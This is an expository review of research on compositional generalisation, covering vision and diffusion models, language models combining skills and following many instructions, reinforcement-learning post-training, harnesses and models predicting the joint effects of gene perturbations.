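In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of a picture, such as the colour and identity of a handwritten digit. Each property had *n* values, and each value occurred in *k* training combinations, so the training data covered *nk* of the *n*² combinations. Other properties, such as position, varied freely.

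With three values per property and two combinations per value, the networks saw six of the nine combinations during training and were almost always right on those. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27% to 95%, with a drop of about 78% for digit recognition. Some properties were much easier, and in every dataset accuracy on at least one fell by only 3% to 17%. If anything, these results understate the losses, because the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the unseen combinations.

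One test of data quantity used only one combination per value and up to four times as many images. Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60% to 80%. But this was an extreme case. If every red digit is a 3 and every green digit is a 7, a network can name both the colour and the digit from the colour alone, and more such pictures will not reveal the mistake.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of data quantity against variety in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 combinations. The training sets contained 8, 16 or 24 of these combinations and 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total.

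Training on more combinations helped even when the total number of images stayed the same, but adding images without adding combinations gave no consistent improvement. With about 15,000 images, the models drew both the shape and the colour of unseen combinations correctly in 38.4% of attempts after training on 8 combinations, 89.6% after 16 and 100% after 24. Meanwhile, the number of images per combination fell from 1,875 to 625. The 38.4% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation as large as the average.

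### How much variety is enough?

In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, networks that saw less than about 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75% coverage they reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and above 75% they exceeded 90% on most datasets. If networks always needed three-quarters of all combinations, more varied data would help little in practice, because no dataset can cover that large a share of the combinations in a large system.

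However, the percentage needed depends on how many values each factor has. Sethi and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger sets of shapes and colours, again with about 15,000 images each time. The table shows six of their twelve settings, and the models reached 100% in the other six. The "minimum to connect" column is not from their study. It gives the fewest combinations needed to link all the shapes and colours in one connected graph, as described earlier for additive tables.

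| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Training combinations | Minimum to connect | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 8 | 11 | 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 16 | 15 | 42.0 |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 16 | 19 | 59.1 |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 32 | 23 | 100 (one run) |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 16 | 11 | 89.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 32 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy ranged from 38% to 100% at the same 25% coverage. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of training combinations per shape predicted accuracy better than coverage did, and every setting with at least six per shape reached 100%. With only twelve settings, they could not tell whether this number or the total number of combinations mattered more.

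The three weakest settings also had either fewer combinations than the minimum needed to connect or only one more than that minimum, while the others exceeded it by at least five. This fits the theory of additive tables, but drawing a picture is not addition, and the experiment wasn't designed to test the idea.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) found the same effect of size in robot learning. Each command consisted of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and training always used one-third of the possible commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, training used 16 of 48 commands, and the success rate on the rest was 29%. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, training used 60 of 180, and the success rate on the rest was 85.1%.

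Variety did not help with every pair of factors. When the diffusion models had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right in only about 10% of attempts at unseen combinations, even at 75% nominal coverage. In most of these pictures, neighbouring objects merged into one blob.

### When two combinations per value suffice

Uselis and colleagues also proved that far fewer combinations can be enough if a network represents pictures in a suitable way. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector. The representation is *linearly factored* if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

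$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red circle}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{circle}}$$

It follows that

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red circle}} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{red square}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{blue square}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{blue circle}}$$

because the vectors for blue and square cancel out. A linear classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, so its scores obey the same equation. Suppose that it has learned to give a "red" score of 1 to red pictures and 0 to others. For the unseen red circle, the score is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The "circle" score is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so the classifier names both properties correctly.

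With *n* values for each property, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. For ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would determine the other 80. The 20 must form a connected graph, as in an additive table, because the cancellation works only if a chain of training combinations links red to circle. The proof also assumes that the vectors for the values point in sufficiently independent directions, which is impossible when the representation is too small for the number of values.

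The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the linearly factored representation already exists and also holds for pictures of unseen combinations. Networks trained from scratch developed such a representation only when coverage was high. At about 25% coverage, a final classifier fitted to examples of every combination could already identify both properties perfectly from the networks' representations. But those representations were not yet linearly factored, so a classifier fitted only to the training combinations made mistakes on the rest. Two combinations per value are therefore enough to train a classifier on a linearly factored representation, but usually not enough for a network to learn that representation.

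### Rules that never occur together

In the puzzle experiment by Gangloff and Hůla, the results depended heavily on which combinations were missing from the training data. The earlier results were for networks that received a symbolic description of the active rules. Other networks had to infer the rules from two solved puzzles instead. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each kind of network solved completely.

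| What was new in the test | Description of rules | Two solved puzzles | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 99.2 | 95.2 | 60.5 |
| The set of rules | 98.5 | 95.4 | 65.4 |
| Pairs of rules from two groups never mixed in training | 67.6 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| A rule, with every pair of its components seen together | 79.0 | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| A rule, with some pair of its components never seen together | 34.6 | 65.0 | 52.1 |

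The last two rows of the table concern rules that link two columns of the grid. One such rule requires each value in column 6 to be three higher than the value beside it in column 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1. For the last row of the table, the training data included rules linking rows of the grid and other rules about columns, but none linking two columns. The network then did worse with the description than with no information at all. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always receives a correct description never learns to infer rules from the grid. When they blanked out the description for half of the training puzzles, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 58.8%.

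A few training rule sets that mixed the two groups recovered much of the accuracy lost by keeping them separate. The training data always had 500 rule sets. When 25 of them mixed the groups, accuracy with descriptions rose from 67.6% to 89.2%, although only 34% of the cross-group pairs in the test had occurred in training. With 100 mixed sets it reached 96.6%, so 25 were enough for most of the gain.

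Adding more rule sets without the missing link helped much less. In a related test, the researchers doubled the number of training rule sets to 1,000 but still left out all links between columns. Accuracy on puzzles with column links rose from 36.4% to 43.1%, still below the 47.2% for a network with no information.

### Is scale alone enough?

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The paper reports that scaling up the data and the model is enough to make ordinary networks generalise to new combinations, without any built-in modular structure.

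As in the teacher-student experiments, each task mixed a few modules, but the network also received a description of the task. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on unseen tasks. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence naming the modules and a set of worked examples.

But "data" in this study means the number of different tasks. The researchers generated fresh examples of each training task throughout, so no task was short of examples. In the terms used here, they scaled variety, and their results agree with those of Uselis and Sethi. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 also grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. As with the robot's commands, a larger system needs more training combinations but a smaller share of the possible ones.

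The kind of variety also mattered, because generalisation suffered when a module was missing from training or when the tasks fell into disconnected groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that an ordinary network cannot avoid the problem with disconnected groups, because different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data. The first version of their paper had the more sweeping title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

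Larger models did help when there were enough tasks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. A network that memorises every task has to grow exponentially with the number of modules per task. The researchers prove that the number of neurons needed to compute the tasks from their modules grows only in proportion to the size of the pool. They leave open whether training will find this solution.

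They also found a link to the representations that Uselis and colleagues studied. In networks that generalised well, a linear formula could recover the current task's modules from the hidden activity. Networks that generalised badly had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules directly.

### Rare concepts in web data

Outside such experiments, nobody controls which combinations occur. Uselis and colleagues examined adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and found that most never occurred. Even some pairs of ordinary words, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", were rare or missing.

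In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues linked the performance of image–text models to how often each concept appeared in the training data. A 2025 study by Wiedemer and others also linked performance to frequency. These results cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, because a concept that appears more often usually also appears in more combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues varied how often each module appeared in training. Making a few modules much more common than the rest did no harm, but making a few very rare clearly reduced accuracy on unseen tasks. The problem was therefore too little exposure to the rare modules rather than imbalance itself. This suggests that adding more pictures of common concepts to web data will do little to improve accuracy on rare ones.

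Training on web-scale data gives models part of the structure they need. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The researchers estimated a vector for each value of a property, such as a particular colour, from only two combinations, then used these vectors to classify unseen combinations. One model or the other exceeded 90% accuracy on colour, orientation, digits and backgrounds, but neither was perfect across all properties. Both did better when the researchers trained a classifier on more varied combinations, so pretraining had not removed the need for variety.

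Image generators show a similar pattern. Redhardt and colleagues asked four of them for unusual scenes, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. They succeeded more often on kinds of scene whose elements a linear formula could recover from the generators' internal activity. This is only a correlation, and another AI model judged whether each picture was correct.

These findings are hard to turn into a target for real datasets. In the experiments, the researchers knew every factor and could count the combinations. Redhardt and colleagues note that the process that generates real-world data is mostly unknown, so nobody can say which training distribution would be varied enough.

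### Values outside the training range

Training on more combinations of familiar values does not necessarily help a model with an unfamiliar value. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models to draw an arrow at a requested position and angle, using only the angles 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Models trained on 75% of the combinations correctly drew every unseen combination of a familiar position and angle. When asked for angles near 0°, they put the arrows in the right place but drew almost all of them at the nearest trained angle, and none within 5° of the requested angle.

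These models had few angles to learn from, and their input did not represent 359° as next to 0°. Other models were trained only on rotation, with every whole degree from 45° to 315° and an input that did represent this. Their results varied widely across ten training runs. Four runs extended the pattern across the whole missing range with an average error below 2°, three had average errors of 8° to 15°, and three failed badly near 0°. All ten had been equally accurate inside the training range.

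Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to how far the models could extrapolate in size, position, rotation or number of objects. A model with about 14 times as many parameters extrapolated better on average in position and number, but not in size or rotation.

An unfamiliar value can also reduce accuracy on properties that remain familiar. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, a position outside the training range reduced accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size did not affect position, shape or colour.

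## Do language models combine skills they learned separately?

A language model can answer every part of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. That alone does not mean it failed to combine the parts, because small errors accumulate. If a task has *k* independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets all of them right with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k$$

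A model that is 95% reliable on each step completes ten steps 60% of the time. To complete ten steps 90% of the time, it would need to be about 99% reliable on each. If the steps differ in difficulty, the expected success rate is the product of their separate success rates. Only a result below this baseline is evidence that the model fails to combine skills.

A result below the baseline can have several causes. The model may lack one of the skills, which testing each skill separately should reveal. It may have every skill but fail when they are combined in an unfamiliar way. Or it may have too much to do at once, in which case adding unrelated work should hurt its performance similarly, and giving it more room to reason should improve it.

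The baseline also has to use the success rates of a single model, because averages over several models can be misleading. Suppose one model follows 90% of instructions and another follows 10%. Their average is 50%, which gives a predicted rate of 0.5^8, or 0.4%, for following all of eight instructions. But the better model follows all eight 43% of the time (0.9^8) and the other almost never does, so the true average is about 22%.

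### When the model has all the facts

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine historical dates. One question asks for the order of four events: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a failure to combine only if the model had given each fact consistently when they reworded the question and had answered each sub-question correctly on its own.

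Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave individual facts correctly 88% to 90% of the time. On questions that combined two verified facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but the gap between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 is unlikely to be chance, and missing facts cannot explain it.

On longer questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 70% to 81% of the time. The *p*^*k* baseline is harder to calculate here because the researchers verified the dates but not the model's ability to compare them. The two-event questions can't be used to estimate how often the model compares dates correctly, because their events are more than 50 years apart and easy to put in order.

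Many of the failures occurred because the standard prompt allowed only one to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length before answering, it solved 23 of 32 longer questions that it had got wrong. Its failure rate then stayed between 19% and 29% as the number of facts grew, instead of rising from 57% to 92%. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures across their models and attributed 28% of them to scoring or formatting.

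### Too many instructions, or too many tasks

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 instructions at a time. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" and with no word longer than eight letters. Simple programs checked every response, so the results do not depend on another AI model's judgement.

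GPT-5.5 did best. It followed every instruction in at least half of its responses until it was given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six instructions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

The failures were nearly independent. For most pairs of instructions, a model that broke one was hardly more likely to break the other, and the average correlation was 0.067. The main exceptions were instructions that depended on the same feature of the text. A wrong number of sentences, for example, breaks every instruction that relies on the sentence count. With eight instructions, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. (Raising 41% to the eighth power gives 0.08%, but the 15 models differ so much that this repeats the averaging mistake described above.)

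Independent failures explain why following all the instructions is so much harder than following one, but not why *p* itself fell from about 72% for a single instruction to 41% with eight. Vasileva's results suggest that this drop comes from overload. Performance declined most on instructions that a model has to track throughout the response, such as limits on word length, and much less on those that need a single action, such as including a given word.

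Asking the models to plan first did not help. Giving three of them five attempts at each prompt raised their success rates by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have risen by 51 to 54 points, so the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested overload more directly in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), using unrelated tasks. For each model, they selected questions that it had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several into one prompt. Accumulating errors would make a perfect set of answers less likely without changing the average accuracy on each question. The researchers measured that accuracy in fresh trials, so lucky guesses during selection did not inflate it.

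On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when each prompt contained ten questions. Several smaller models lost more. Nearly all responses stayed well within the models' length limits, so the models did not run out of space.

They had, however, spent less reasoning on each question. In the open models, where the researchers could measure it, the amount of reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions *k*:

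$$\frac{\text{reasoning per question among } k}{\text{reasoning on the question alone}} \approx k^{-0.54}$$

The exponent is a median over models and datasets. With ten questions, each received about 29% of its usual reasoning. Long and short problems lost about the same proportion of their reasoning, but accuracy fell mainly on problems that normally needed long reasoning. Accuracy did not fall on factual questions with one-word answers. The explanation is less certain for Claude Opus 5, because Li and colleagues did not measure its reasoning on each question in the same detail.

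The researchers also avoided most of the loss by putting robust questions into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or separate prompts. This matched the average accuracy of separate prompts and used 43% fewer tokens, the units of text a model generates. The models therefore still had the skills but had divided their effort badly.

### Long calculations, with and without code

Some tasks require a long calculation even for a single step. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a puzzle built around a hidden formula with many terms. Each term is satisfied when three particular inputs out of 12 are all on. Only some of the terms are active in any example, and the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the active terms are satisfied.

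The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and must find the next term. To do this, it has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each example, subtract that contribution and work out which three inputs explain the rest. There are 220 possible answers. The table shows how often two frontier models found the right one, with and without the ability to run code.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
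|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Accumulating errors may be enough to explain the large fall without code. On average, half of the known terms are active in each example, so checking the active ones in all 32 examples takes about 240 checks with 15 known terms and about 2,000 with 127. If each check were right 99.8% of the time and all of them had to be right, the success rate would be 62% with 15 terms and 2% with 127. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60% and 3%. This estimate is rough, because a solver could use fewer examples or tolerate a few mistakes.

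Code removes most of this problem because the computer carries out the checks almost without error. In a follow-up test, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with code, then switched off code execution for the next step. The working program was still in the prompt, but accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the level of guessing.

### Skills that work only with familiar partners

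Overload and accumulating errors could explain nearly everything the studies so far found. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) directly compares the success rate on combined skills with the product of the skills' separate success rates, and the combined rate is far lower. The researchers trained a separate block of 20 input vectors for each skill and placed it in front of the task, leaving the language model itself unchanged. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each pair, turning that result into 66747328.

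Four base models averaged between 0.9% and 6.4% accuracy with both blocks in one prompt. When the researchers used a separate call for each skill and passed the result of the first call to the second, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. For every base model, accuracy on each of the 27 ordered pairs of skills was significantly below the product of the two skills' separate success rates.

Two calls also give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so this comparison alone does not rule out overload. In a further test, the researchers retrained each skill next to particular partner blocks on two Qwen models, and median accuracy on the combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then kept the work the same but swapped in partner blocks trained separately for the same operations. Median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone.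 The retrained skills had adapted to particular blocks rather than to the operations those blocks performed. The earlier teacher–student networks failed similarly when no training task linked their groups of modules.

These skills are unusual, however, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. Skills described in words combined better. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 18 pairs of edits to different fields of a record. With written instructions, one call making both edits did about as well as two separate calls on 16 pairs, while the learned blocks interfered with each other on all 18. The incompatibility is therefore a serious problem for libraries of separately trained skills, but it may be less common in ordinary prompting.

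### Training on parts and training on wholes

Developers often improve language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful responses more likely. A single operation is easier to check than a long task, so developers might hope to train operations separately and have the model combine them later.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether models combine separately learned skills, using lists, search trees and other data structures. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations did little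 to improve performance on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions.

The gap was largest when the model had to work through several branches and merge their results. Both copies were nearly perfect on the individual operations, but as the composed tasks grew, the score of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero. Both copies received the same number of training steps, but the one trained on sequences practised more operations in total because each sequence contains several.

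Part of the explanation is that a composed task produces situations that rarely occur in separate exercises. If ε is the error rate on single operations in training and *T* is the number of steps in the composed task, He and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{composed task fails}) \leq C_T\,\varepsilon$$

The factor *C*ₜ compares how often each situation arises in composed tasks with how often it occurs in the single-operation training. Its smallest possible value is *T*. At that value, an error rate of 1% over 20 steps gives a bound of 20%, close to the 18% from the *p*^*k* baseline. But if the training data include some situation only a tenth as often as the composed tasks would require, *C*ₜ is at least 200 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The *p* from separate tests can therefore be too high for the situations that arise halfway through a task.

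Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation. If an error in that first operation ruins the final result, a model that reliably completes sequences must also get the first operation right.

Training on composed tasks also has limits. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combined different numbers of dates. The table shows how often the model failed when it had all the separate facts. The last three columns also include some questions with seven, nine and eleven facts, respectively.

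| Numbers of facts in training questions | 2 facts (%) | 4 facts (%) | 6 facts (%) | 8 facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

Training on questions with up to six facts helped greatly on those questions but only slightly on questions with eight facts. Adding eight-fact questions to the training data halved the remaining failure rate on such questions.

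Results on the number game Countdown are more encouraging. Players combine given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, they can use 9, 3 and 4 to reach 7 with 9 ÷ 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns.

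The model could already write such expressions before reinforcement learning, but it almost never used them in the right puzzles. Reinforcement learning taught it when to use them, even though the training puzzles did not include any.

Models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers also solved some larger ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. They were less reliable when given a single attempt.

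The structure of a solution affected accuracy, as did its length. For four-number solutions that ended in a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when the division joined two parts of equal length, as in (A + B) ÷ (C + D). It was right 61% of the time for patterns such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), where it has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the rest. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead.

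These results are compatible with He and colleagues' because every Countdown puzzle in training already required combining operations. Training a model to combine some skills can help it with other combinations, but training it on each skill alone often does not.

### A behaviour can disappear without being forgotten

A model can also fail in a new context even when it has the necessary skill. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to fail in this way. They gave a small Gemma model the same multiple-choice questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the start.

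The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the opposite. Afterwards, the model responded as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model began to respond almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

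The model had not lost the ability to answer the questions, since it was still answering the same ones under the other label. Training had changed which character it used. Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* to prompt *x*, each π*ᵢ* is one learned behaviour, and *wᵢ* is its share. In the idealised analysis, reinforcement learning changes only the shares. In the long run, only the behaviours with the highest average reward on the training tasks keep a nonzero share. If two behaviours earn the same highest reward, the share of the one that was more common at the start grows relative to the other's.

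This matters for how a model will act in contexts absent from training. A model could learn to be careful everywhere, or only in situations that resemble its training tasks. Both behaviours earn the same reward in training, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the first. As with the missing cell in the delivery table, success on the observed cases does not determine what the model will do in the others.

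In a version with six labels, training on any three taught the model to refuse questions with the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and training on tasks labelled 2025 did not fix poor performance on tasks labelled 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not fix performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept updating the model on current tasks would therefore see good results after each update and poor results the following year.

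The experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Barzdukas and colleagues built the link between labels and behaviour into their models, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like these examples. Even so, tests of a model's abilities in familiar contexts would miss this kind of problem.

### What a harness can add

A *harness* is the software around a language model that selects the model's input, runs its code and passes results from one call to another. It can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the prompt and lets the model write code that splits the document and sends each piece to a separate model call.

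The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without it, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. On some tasks, a simpler harness that only ran code also did well, because one short program could handle a document of any length. The separate calls mattered more when the model had to read and judge every passage.

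The same approach transferred to new subjects when the tasks had a similar structure. For example, the model with the harness became better at finding similar mathematics problems after training to find documents with a similar writing style. Zhang and colleagues also trained individual calls on simpler, artificial versions of harder tasks. The resulting system, RLM-27B, outperformed its starting model by an average of 26.9% in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

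The harness helps because, like the built-in overlay rule in the earlier image experiments, it supplies part of the rule for combining the pieces. It also has the same limitation, because the task must divide into pieces that the model can handle and the model has to find that division. Zhang and colleagues call these pieces "locally in-distribution", but they use the term for prompts the model can respond to reasonably, even if its training data contained no similar prompts.

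The small models in many of these experiments are a poor guide to frontier models, which have improved quickly on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, has interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. The best score recorded by the foundation rose from 0.50% at the test's launch in March 2026 to 62.7% on its standard harness in September.

An optimist can argue that memorised answers are unlikely to explain such a rise on new puzzles, so models must be getting better at combining exploration, inference and planning. Several of the failures above also shrank when models had more room to reason or could run code. If overload causes most failures in practice, better tools and a better division of work may remove many of them without training models on every combination of skills.

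A sceptic can reply that a puzzle may be new as a whole while its parts and many of their combinations are familiar from training. Even with a standard harness, which makes comparisons between models fairer, the score measures the model and the harness together and does not show how much each contributed. Success on the puzzles also does not rule out a hidden dependence on context like the one that Barzdukas and colleagues built.

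The optimist has the better case on tasks that divide into checkable steps, where code and separate calls worked well even on problems far longer than those in training. The sceptic has the better case where nobody can check the intermediate results or list the contexts the model will have to work in. To distinguish between the two explanations for the ARC-AGI-3 scores, researchers would have to run older and newer models with and without the same harness, on puzzles whose combinations they know are missing from the training data.

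## Can models predict the joint effect of two gene changes?

Cells offer a cleaner test of unseen combinations than language does. Each factor is a known gene that biologists can change alone or with another, and the sum of the separate effects gives a precise baseline that a model's prediction should beat. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and laboratories have measured very few of these pairs. According to *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026), the most widely used dataset has 128 pairs suitable for such a test, and a second has 44.

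Norman and colleagues published the larger dataset in 2019. They used a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make chosen genes more active in K562 cells, a human cancer cell line. They then counted the RNA molecules in individual cells to measure how active every other gene had become. Each pair of changes therefore has thousands of outcomes, one for each "read-out" gene.

As with the delivery times, the additive prediction for changing genes A and B together is *y*_A + *y*_B − *y*₀. Here *y*₀ is a read-out gene's average level in unchanged cells, and *y*_A and *y*_B are its levels after each single change. These levels are logarithms, so if changing A alone doubles the read-out gene's RNA and changing B alone quadruples it, the additive prediction is an eightfold rise. A sixfold rise would be a *buffering* interaction, because the joint effect has the expected direction but is smaller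 than predicted, while a larger rise than predicted, such as tenfold, would be *synergistic*.

### Seven deep models against addition

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven models on Norman's data. Five were foundation models, large networks already trained on measurements from many cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The last three were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step that turned their output into gene levels. The other two models were GEARS, which uses a database of gene functions, and CPA.

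The version of the data they used has 100 genes changed alone and 124 pairs changed together. The researchers trained the models on all 100 single changes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62. They did this for five random splits of the pairs. They compared the models with the additive prediction and with a "no change" baseline, which always predicts the levels in unchanged cells. Neither baseline uses data on pairs.

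Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive prediction on the 1,000 most active genes. Other choices of genes and a correlation-based score gave the same overall result.

The researchers then tested whether the models could find interactions. With 124 pairs and 1,000 read-out genes, there were 124,000 candidates. Most differed little from the additive prediction, forming a narrow peak around zero. The researchers counted the 5,035 that lay too far outside this peak as interactions, at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about 250 are probably false alarms. Buffering interactions made up 2.3% of all candidates and synergistic ones 0.6%. Most of the remaining interactions involved genes that the two single changes pushed in opposite directions.

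These shares are weak evidence about the other 200 million pairs. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systema* that Norman's team chose genes involved in the cell cycle and red blood cell formation.

A model counts as predicting an interaction when its prediction differs from the additive prediction by more than a set threshold. No model found interactions better than the no-change baseline at any threshold. The baseline does better than one might expect because its predictions differ most from the additive ones when the single effects are large, the only case where large buffering interactions can occur. By definition, it never predicts a synergy. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering interactions, and the synergies they predicted were rarely correct.

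### Variance compression

For most read-out genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same level whichever genes had been changed. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but considerably less than the measurements. Li, You and colleagues (2026) call this *variance compression* in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. They compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a foundation model to a task, moved the predicted changes towards the dataset average. For scGPT, longer fine-tuning made this worse.

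Suppose, for example, that four pairs change a read-out gene by 0, 0, 0 and 4 units, and a model cannot tell which pair will cause the large change. If it predicts the average, 1, for all four, its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. If it predicts 4 for one of the wrong pairs and 0 for the rest, its error is (16 + 16)/4 = 8. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours predicting the average, which misses the one strong response.

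Compression especially affects synergies because they exceed even the sum of the single-gene effects. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models underestimated them. Compression also distorts the predicted variation between cells. Statistical tests for whether a gene's expression has changed compare the average shift with this variation, so a model can predict the average profile almost correctly and still misidentify the affected genes.

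### Neither, one or both genes seen

In a separate task, Li and colleagues tested seven of the 13 methods on gene pairs. During training, the models had seen changes to neither gene, one of them, or both. In the terms used earlier, a pair with both genes seen is a new combination of familiar values, while the other pairs include at least one unseen value.

Most models predicted the full profile of gene levels significantly better when both genes were familiar than when neither was. Some methods showed the same trend when the researchers scored only the changes from unchanged cells. But when one or both genes were familiar, additive and linear baselines often did better than the complex models.

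Buffering pairs scored higher than synergistic pairs on the full profile but lower on the changes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the response. A buffered cell stays closer to its normal state, so a prediction of little change fits its profile well, whereas a synergy produces a large change that stands out from the noise. A model may therefore score high on synergistic pairs by predicting the direction of the changes correctly, without predicting the extra effect that makes the pairs synergistic.

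### The case for the models

The original claims for GEARS were much more favourable. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) tested it on 131 gene pairs from Norman's data. Its error was more than 30% lower than that of existing methods, and 53% lower when neither gene had been changed in training. For three types of interaction, including synergy, the *R*² between predicted and measured strengths was about 0.4 for GEARS and close to 0 for CPA.

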